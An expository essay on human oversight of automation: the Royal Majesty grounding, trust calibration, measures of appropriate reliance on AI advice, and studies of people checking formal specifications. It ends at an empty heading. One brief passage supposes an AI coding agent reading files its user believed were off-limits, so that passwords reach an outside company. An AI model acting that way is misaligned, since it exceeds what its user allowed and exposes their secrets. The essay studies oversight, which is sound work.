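# How Operators' Understanding of Automated Systems Affects Reliance and Oversight

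## What operators do and what it means to understand a system

An automated system does work that a person would otherwise do, such as steering a ship, keeping a car at a set distance from the one ahead, running a chemical plant or drafting a letter. In most cases a person, the operator, still answers for the result and can accept what the system does, check it, correct it or stop it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long believed that operators choose better among these options when they understand the system. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because people use the word "understanding" for several kinds of knowledge.

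### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At about 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The grounding injured nobody but cost the owner about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The officers on watch believed the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

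The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the receiver and its antenna came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's current position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. These estimates did not account for wind or current. A steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways for the rest of the voyage, and neither the autopilot nor the crew corrected for it.

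The receiver's warning was a one-second chirp, followed by the letters SOL and DR in small characters on a screen in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected the receiver's external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark, because the designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks.

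The officers relied on a different check, a loud alarm that sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. GPS reception had sometimes failed for a few minutes on earlier voyages, making the map on the radar screen jump about and usually setting off the alarm. The crew called this "chopping" and had learned by trial and error which steering mode to select before silencing the alarm. On this voyage the map didn't jump and the alarm didn't sound, so they saw no reason to doubt the GPS.

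With the receiver in its fallback mode, however, the alarm was comparing two dead-reckoning estimates. Both used the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The NTSB thought it likely that the officers did not know about this limitation. Knowing about it could have changed what they did. An officer who knew that the two estimates shared their inputs would not have taken the alarm's silence as evidence that the position was correct. That officer would also have had a reason to check the Loran-C, a separate receiver on the bridge that took its position from radio stations on land. When the master had the Loran-C checked after the grounding, it showed the ship's true position.

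It is harder to judge how much difference the knowledge would have made. The officers knew what SOL and DR meant and still did not notice them. The chief officer identified the buoy at the entrance to the lane from radar alone, and probably had the wrong buoy. The second officer never saw the next one, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports and did nothing. Ordinary seamanship would have saved the ship without any understanding of the alarms. The NTSB concluded that the crew might also have avoided the accident if the autopilot had compared the GPS with the Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) retold the grounding from the crew's point of view and emphasized how automation had changed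 the job, creating new ways to make errors and delaying the point at which anyone could catch them.

Still, the fact the officers lacked mattered more than its place in this list suggests, because it affected how they interpreted everything else. The second officer explained the missing buoy by supposing that the radar had failed to pick it up, which is reasonable if the ship's position is beyond doubt.

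### Watching and stepping in

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a machine acts and a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of its difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She started from the observation that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. As a result, the operator has to handle the hardest cases with very little practice at them.

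When stepping in to control a process, an experienced plant operator can move it to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again, and will find this out when the process is misbehaving. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

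Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice if an alarm stops working. Operators are traditionally made to keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted in 1983 that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In 1995, the master of the Royal Majesty required his officers to plot the ship's position every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS screen without noticing the letters, a few centimetres away, that indicated the coordinates were unreliable.

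Bainbridge's paper argues from a handful of studies, mostly of process plants, and does not measure how large these effects are. It concludes that the systems that fail least often may need the most investment in training, because their operators learn so little from the work itself. Written procedures cannot fill this gap because they cannot cover every event, and employers then rely on operators to supply the intelligence that the procedures lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the whole field, which tends to treat variation in what people do as a fault, even though procedures and training would rarely work without it.

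### Mental models

Operators understand a system through a mental model, a picture of the system that they use to explain and predict its behaviour. *What are mental models?* traces the idea back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram of a state of affairs and experimenting on it in the mind. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry small-scale models of reality in their heads and use them to anticipate events. His example, in a passage reprinted by the blog Farnam Street, was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations in the same way as the tide does, so its output rises and falls with the water. A mental model can likewise be useful even if it resembles the system only in the few respects that matter for the prediction.

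Engineers studying manual control, such as vehicle steering, were using the idea of mental models by the 1960s, well before most psychologists did. Two influential books titled *Mental Models* appeared in 1983. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie describe Philip Johnson-Laird's as a general treatment and the collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens as dealing with particular cases, such as how people think about heat and electricity.

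Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, compared existing definitions of mental models and settled on one based on what the models are for. They defined a mental model as whatever allows a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They acknowledged that if "mental model" is only another name for knowledge, the research can show only that people need to know something to do their jobs. Tying the term to description, explanation and prediction helps, but they did not think it solved this problem.

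Nobody can observe a mental model directly. In an experiment by Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens, which Rouse and Morris discuss, some people trained by controlling a system by hand and others by watching an automatic controller. The first group was clearly better at monitoring afterwards. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models. That is plausible, but the finding is about performance, and Rouse and Morris warned that such results give only indirect insight into what a model contains.

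### Four ways of knowing a system

Adaptive cruise control illustrates the different kinds of knowledge an operator may have. The driver sets a speed and a following distance. The car holds that speed on an open road and slows down when it comes up behind another vehicle. Suppose the system relies on radar, and its software ignores echoes from stationary objects because otherwise the car would brake for every road sign and bridge.

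Knowing the *specification* means knowing a statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, the manual for this car might include a statement that the system does not respond to stationary vehicles. *Functional understanding* is knowing what the system does and how to use it, such as which button sets the distance and that touching the brake switches the system off. *Structural understanding* is knowing how the system produces its behaviour. In this car, the radar measures distance and closing speed, and the software discards still objects, picks out a vehicle in the lane and adjusts the throttle and brakes accordingly.

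*Intuitive understanding* is the ability to predict what the system will do in a new case without looking anything up. For example, an automated car may be following another car that swerves into the next lane, revealing a broken-down van. A driver with intuitive understanding brakes before the system speeds up, because they know it will do so once it loses the car it was following.

A person can have any one of these without the rest. The lawyer who negotiated a fleet purchase can quote the sentence about stationary vehicles, yet may never have touched the controls and may not realise that the sentence covers a queue at a red light. Someone who rents the car for a week learns the buttons in five minutes but assumes that the car detects whatever a driver would notice. A radar engineer from another company could explain why the software discards still objects without having read this manual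 or found the switch, but might not connect the theory with the van in time at motorway speed. A passenger who has commuted in the car for a year may brace before every lurch while knowing nothing about radar, the manual or how to turn the system on.

Researchers have categorised users' understanding of systems in somewhat different ways. Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, divided what software users know into simple sequences of actions, general methods for reaching a goal, and mental models, meaning knowledge of a system's parts, their connections and the processes that change them. The last is close to structural understanding. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, use "functional" and "structural" much as above, except that their structural model includes the functional one. They also cite earlier research on adaptive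 cruise control in which drivers who understood its operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the interface.

The officers of the Royal Majesty had functional understanding. They ran the autopilot daily and had invented their own procedure for chopping, and the master testified that he had read all the manuals. But they didn't know one structural fact about the alarm, and their experience made this gap worse because chopping had taught them to expect a noticeable sign when GPS data was bad.

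### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust links what operators believe about a system to how they use it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving it in charge. Beliefs about the system influence trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on it. People act on that intention if circumstances allow, which they often do not. A driver may trust the cruise control but leave it off on a short trip because setting it is not worth the trouble. Another may distrust it but use it anyway after ten hours at the wheel.

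Operators over-rely on a system when they accept its output although it is wrong, as on the Royal Majesty, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or else the operators would switch the process to manual. This was under-reliance if the controller ran the plant better than the operators did, but she does not say whether it did. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system where, and only where, it does better than the operator would.

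Oversight means watching a system with the ability and authority to notice faults and intervene. Rismani and colleagues, drawing on the European Union's AI Act, describe it as being able to notice, question and intervene. A driver who leaves the cruise control on and keeps an eye on the road is both relying on it and overseeing it. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had the authority to intervene and another position receiver within reach, but in practice he only relied on the system. Sometimes the operator lacks the ability to oversee. Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

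### From instruction to outcomes

The case for teaching operators how their systems work rests on a chain of four links:

1. Instruction improves the operator's mental model.
2. A better mental model improves the operator's predictions of what the system will do.
3. Better predictions improve reliance.
4. Better reliance improves outcomes.

Each link is plausible, but any of them could fail. A trial that records only who took the course and the accident rate cannot show which link failed.

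Instruction may do little to change an operator's mental model. Bainbridge expected people to understand and remember little of what they were taught in a classroom unless it came with practical exercises. The master of the Royal Majesty had read the manuals and spent a month aboard with the master he was replacing, but the NTSB found no sign that he understood the navigation system any better than his officers did.

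A correct mental model can also yield a bad prediction if it is a model of the wrong thing. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a programmer who uses an AI coding agent. A project often contains a list of files that the version-control software should ignore, and those files may hold passwords. The programmer may understand the list correctly and conclude that the agent cannot read the files on it. If the agent can read them, the passwords may go to an outside company.

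The most surprising failures occur at the third link. Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. One group watched a video on how to use it, while the other group's video also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept flawed suggestions at a higher rate, and their letters contained more errors. The researchers had expected this group to catch more of the mistakes, as it had in a pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions it accepted contained errors, against 22% in the other group. They suspect that feeling knowledgeable made people too trusting. The study is small, and people can spot a misspelt word without knowing anything about language models, so it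 is a weak test of whether structural knowledge helps with faults that are hard to see. It does show that people can understand a system better and still rely on it less appropriately.

An operator may stop relying on the system but be too late, or too out of practice, to help. About five minutes before the Royal Majesty grounded, it veered unexpectedly and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He went to the chart room to verify the position, then ordered hard right rudder. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

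## Setting the target for appropriate reliance

Operators can trust automation too much, as in the grounding of the Royal Majesty, or too little, as when they leave a good system switched off. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the first failure *misuse*, which is relying on automation where it is not fit for the job, and the second *disuse*, which is rejecting automation that could do the job. They called an operator's choice to switch automation on or off *use*. To illustrate misuse, Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost the benefit of having them.

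General advice to trust a system more is a poor remedy because it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and advice to trust it less does the opposite. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its good corrections, but they also replaced more of their own right answers with its wrong ones.

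An intervention can also have this effect unintentionally. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations' effect on acceptance did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the gain does not show that people judged the advice better. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, helps only while the system is right more often than it is wrong.

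When a system's errors follow no pattern that an operator could detect, the operator should always rely on the system if it performs better than they do on average, and never if it performs worse. But many systems also make systematic errors, such as a cruise control failing to respond to parked cars. An operator who recognises those cases can do better than one who always or never relies on the system.

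Choosing sceptical operators may not help either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

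### Matching trust to the system

Lee and See asked how closely trust follows a system's capability, and described three properties of well-placed trust.

*Calibration* is how closely an operator's trust in a system matches the system's capability. If a system is right 85% of the time, an operator who expects it to be right 99% of the time trusts it too much, and one who expects 60% trusts it too little.

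*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a hospital has three diagnostic programs that are right 95%, 80% and 60% of the time. A doctor who estimates their accuracy at 82%, 80% and 78% is about right on average, but will follow the worst program almost as readily as the best.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver's trust has high functional specificity if they trust the cruise control to follow a moving car but not to stop for a stationary one. The Royal Majesty officers' trust in the GPS lacked temporal specificity, because it reflected the system's long record and did not change when the antenna cable came apart.

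These properties describe an attitude, but a trainer also needs a target for what operators do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

### Two ratios and a worked example

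The simplest behavioural measure counts how often people end up with the right answer when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Ten of the 22 experiments used it. Its weakness is that a person who already had the same answer as the AI may not have relied on the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer first, show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. They set aside the cases in which the two agreed at the start and calculate two ratios from the rest:

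- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the operator switches to the AI's right answer, out of all those in which the operator was first wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the operator keeps their own right answer, out of all those in which the operator was first right and the AI was wrong.

An operator who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never follows it has the reverse.

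Suppose an operator and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases. Both are right in 690, only the AI is right in 160, only the operator is right in 100, and both give the same wrong answer in 50. The AI alone would get 850 right and the operator alone 790. The table compares these scores with those of two operators who see the AI's answers, one more sceptical than the other. Both operators keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

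| | First operator | Sceptical operator | AI alone | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted, of 160 | 120 | 96 | 160 | 0 |
| Wrong AI answers resisted, of 100 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Final answers right, of 1,000 | 870 | 866 | 850 | 790 |
| Loss if accepting a wrong answer costs 5 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 240 | 164 | 500 | 160 |

The first operator has a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.60, and ends with 690 + 120 + 60 = 870 right answers. The sceptical operator's ratios are 0.60 and 0.80, which give 866. Both do better than the AI alone because they rescue more cases from its errors than they spoil by rejecting its right answers. Schemmer and colleagues write this condition as

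$$\text{RSR} \times IA > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times CA,$$

where *IA* is the number of cases in which only the operator was first right and *CA* the number in which only the AI was. For the first operator, 60 is greater than 40. For the sceptical operator, 80 is greater than 64.

The first operator is slightly ahead if all errors are equally bad, but they seldom are. A doctor who accepts a false all-clear may miss a cancer, while one who rejects a correct all-clear orders an unnecessary scan. If accepting a wrong answer costs five times as much as rejecting a right one, the first operator loses 40 × 5 + 40 = 240 and the sceptical operator loses 20 × 5 + 64 = 164. (The 50 cases that everyone gets wrong add the same amount to each total, so the table leaves them out.)

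The sceptical operator has the smaller loss of the two when the cost ratio is above 1.2. Above 4.8, however, an operator who ignored the AI altogether would do better than both, with a loss of 160. Whoever sets the target therefore first needs at least a rough estimate of how bad each kind of error is.

Real operators can fall well short of the two in the example. In the hotel-review experiment, each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR went from 72% to 69%, which could be chance. Neither group met Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone.

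### Discernment and readiness to object

Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 72% in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because people in that group switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was right (30% of cases) as when it was wrong (28%). They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It treats the operator as a detector of errors. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the operator objects to, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of right outputs that the operator objects to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory's standard formulas to people checking AI work:

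$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the operator tells wrong outputs from right ones, and is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the operator requires before objecting. It is negative for someone who objects readily and positive for someone reluctant to object.

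In the hotel-review experiment, *H* is the RSR and *FA* is one minus the RAIR, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it. These figures are rough because the two ratios come from different cases, and people may have been surer of their first answer in some cases than in others. Still, they suggest that people without highlighting could barely tell good advice from bad, and that highlighting helped a little.

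In the worked example, the first operator has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a criterion of 0.21. The sceptical operator has a sensitivity of 1.09 and a criterion of −0.29, so this operator is mainly more willing to object but also slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone with the first operator's sensitivity who rejected the same 64 right answers would have caught 75 of the wrong ones, whereas the sceptical operator caught 80.

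The theory also gives the best threshold for objecting, given how often the system errs and what each mistake costs. The operator should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. If correct decisions earn no separate reward,

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

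In the example, the AI is right in 160 of the 260 disagreements and wrong in 100, so β* is 1.6 if the two mistakes are equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer from the AI is five times as bad as objecting to a right one, β* falls to 0.32, and the operator should object even when the evidence somewhat favours the AI.

By this standard, the sceptical operator should be even more sceptical. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, an operator with the same sensitivity and the best threshold would resist about 94 of the 100 wrong answers and accept only about 50 of the 160 right ones. The loss would be about 138, compared with 160 from ignoring the AI. The operator can therefore tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to make the AI worth consulting, but only with a stricter threshold.

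The best threshold also depends on the system's output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) considers people working with an alarm that classifies each item as signal or noise. They do best with two thresholds, one for when the alarm sounds and one for when it doesn't. A baggage screener, for example, should need less evidence to open a bag when the alarm has sounded.

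*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can hide a change in operators' threshold for objecting to a system's output. Two groups of operators may get the same number of cases right even though one lets far more errors through and the other raises far more false alarms. Teaching operators how a system fails might improve their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell its errors from its correct outputs, while operators who see the errors but hesitate to object may only need to know how serious each kind of mistake is.

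Short tests make both quantities hard to measure. If a test contains four errors and the operator catches all of them, the formula gives an infinite sensitivity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Combining the results of several tests is better.

### Using a system too much or in the wrong cases

The usual way of counting over-reliance can also produce a contradiction. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet most of their errors may come from accepting its wrong advice, which suggests they relied on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

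They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four average scores, measured in whatever the decision pays:

- *B* is the score the person actually achieves.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best choice between the two answers.
- *R*ᵐ is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person does.
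- *R*₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.

The *reliance loss*, (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀), measures the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The *discrimination loss*, (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀), measures the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing by *R* − *R*₀ expresses each loss as a fraction of the most the person and the AI could gain from working together.

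In the worked example, each right answer earns one point. An ideal decision-maker who could always tell whether the human or the AI was right would score 950, which is 100 points more than the AI alone. In the disagreements, the first operator accepts 120 of the AI's right answers and 40 of its wrong ones, for a total of 160. The AI was right in exactly 160 disagreements, so this operator's reliance level is perfect and the reliance loss is zero. All 80 lost points come from choosing the wrong cases in which to accept the AI's answer, so telling this operator to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem.

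The sceptical operator follows the AI in only 116 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who followed it that many times would reach 906. The operator therefore loses 44 points by using the AI too little and another 40 by following it in the wrong cases. These figures overstate what a person can achieve, because the available information seldom identifies the right answer every time. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark calculated this way as an upper bound.

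Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They concluded that explanations should help people recognise when an AI is likely to fail, and that adjusting people's overall trust would achieve less.

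In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at the task. People who were told the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the humans, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

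### Objections to these measures

The two ratios require people to answer before they see the advice, which changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case may react differently to advice. Earlier research suggested that answering first can reduce over-reliance. It may also make people stick to their first answer, which could partly explain why so few switched in the hotel-review experiment. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments required a first answer, so this affects most of the evidence.

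The size of the effect is uncertain. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately and others only after making their own. Guo and colleagues report that the two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy or in either type of error. A bigger difficulty is that in much supervisory work, operators have no chance to give a first answer. A driver using cruise control, for example, does not decide how hard to brake before seeing what the car does. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating what operators would have done from the decisions of people who worked without the system, but this too is only an approximation.

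All of these measures also require a known correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses overseers of hiring systems, who must watch for discrimination as well as inaccuracy. The company that built the system and the employer that uses it may interpret fairness differently, and it is unclear whose interpretation the overseer should apply. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that signal detection theory can cover unfair outputs, but only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness. The same decisions could give an overseer a high sensitivity score under one standard and a low score under another. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines personal and moral advice, for which there may be no single correct answer. Researchers can still record whether people follow such advice, but they cannot measure whether following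 it was right.

Even when the right answer is known, it can be a misleading guide to how well someone decided. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, the loan officer accepts both predictions, and one borrower defaults. By the usual definition, the officer relied appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, although nothing distinguished them at the time. Likewise, someone who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case. Conversely, an operator who accepts every output without checking it can get good results by luck.

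Fok and Weld call the usual definition *outcome-graded* reliance. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than them. They also warn against equating good reliance with good performance. In one example, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, and both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time but gives explanations that let them check every answer. Both accept its right answers and solve the other cases themselves. Their reliance is almost perfect, yet Avery gets 82% right and Blake 55%.

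Strategy-graded reliance depends on what a person knows when they judge whether they or the AI is more likely to be right. Someone who knows only the AI's past record can do no better than always follow whichever is usually right, the AI or themselves. To improve on that, they must know something about the particular case. In Fok and Weld's example, experienced photographers leave the camera's exposure on automatic most of the time but override it in snowy landscapes, because they know the camera can set the exposure wrongly there.

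## Whether people can judge a system from its specification

A system's specification is one place to learn in which cases the system will fail. Engineers write some specifications in formal logic, which gives every symbol one exact meaning. Many researchers have assumed that people can therefore read such a specification and know what the system will do.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen over time, makes systems interpretable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited social-science research in support, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers were confusing precise meaning with being interpretable to people. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still calls temporal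 logics "compact and interpretable", although it adds that writing rules in them is error-prone, especially for non-experts.

### A rule about a red light

A precise rule can still mislead its readers. Here is a short one about a red light:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{Red} \Rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{Red} \,\land\, \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\text{Red})\big)$$

**G** means "at every step", **X** means "at the next step", ⇒ means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that.

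The rule applies only when the light is on, so it allows a light that never comes on, or one that stays dark for a thousand steps and then starts blinking. Readers can miss these cases because it is natural to picture a light that blinks forever. A dead bulb satisfies the rule, even if staff use the light to see whether a machine is working. The engineer could close this gap by requiring the light to be on at the first step.

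In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave this rule and others to students on a university logic course and to researchers who already knew some temporal logic. Several people answered that the light blinks forever. Overall, the students mistranslated 23% of the formulas into English in one round and 24% in another, and the researchers mistranslated 15%. Both groups made more mistakes when writing formulas, with the students getting 47% wrong in both rounds and the researchers 28%.

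Students had particular trouble with the word "until". In temporal logic, "the gate stays shut until the train has passed" is false if the train never passes, however long the gate stays shut. Half of the students in the larger round and nine of the 11 in the smaller one missed this.

After translating a specification's formulas, a user still has to judge whether its rules describe what people want, which engineers call validation. A computer can often check whether a system obeys the rules, but validation requires a person to consider everything the rules allow and ask whether any of it would be unacceptable.

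### Checking the rules of a game

Siu and colleagues tested validation with a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red opponents, who never moved. Participants saw a map and a set of rules that limited blue's movements, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that the rules allowed a plan in which blue lost. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which can attach numbers and time limits to each condition.

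The 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check systems. They learned the notation, answered practice questions with feedback and then judged 30 cases each, earning extra money for right answers.

On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

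Participants tended to approve the rules they read. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan, and they saw signs of the same bias when they reanalysed data from Greenman's study. In signal detection terms, participants were reluctant to object, which is dangerous when checking whether a system is safe.

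Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so these experts' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Siu and colleagues note in the experts' defence that people who work with formal methods seldom check rules by hand.

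The experiment also showed each participant some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, which the reader follows through yes-or-no conditions. Participants preferred the English, and several complained about the symbols, but accuracy did not measurably differ between the formats, so the notation cannot be the main difficulty. The length of the rules made no measurable difference either, but even the longest were equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text, far less than a real system would need. Translating a specification into plain language for training may please operators without helping them find its gaps.

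### Making readers show their work

The participants may have read too passively. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *STL* with 55 people, using active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it.

In their version of the game, an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged ten rule sets as valid or invalid. A control group answered directly. Two other groups had to draw three winning paths for the agent that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed them before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

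| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures exclude eight people who gave up. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The scores are not comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment, where people chose among three answers. Drawing paths took about twice as long, and the gain of four or five points could be due to chance. But with only about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of ten points. It also lasted a single session, whereas the strongest evidence for active learning comes from courses that run for a semester or more.

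The paths people drew suggest why some of them judged wrongly. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules, so some people had misread or ignored them. But reading the rules correctly was not enough. When a rule set was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than people who rejected it. They could find three legal paths that won without noticing that another legal path lost.

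One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases. They also wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who search for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in logic. They did not test either idea.

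### Specifications written for reviewers

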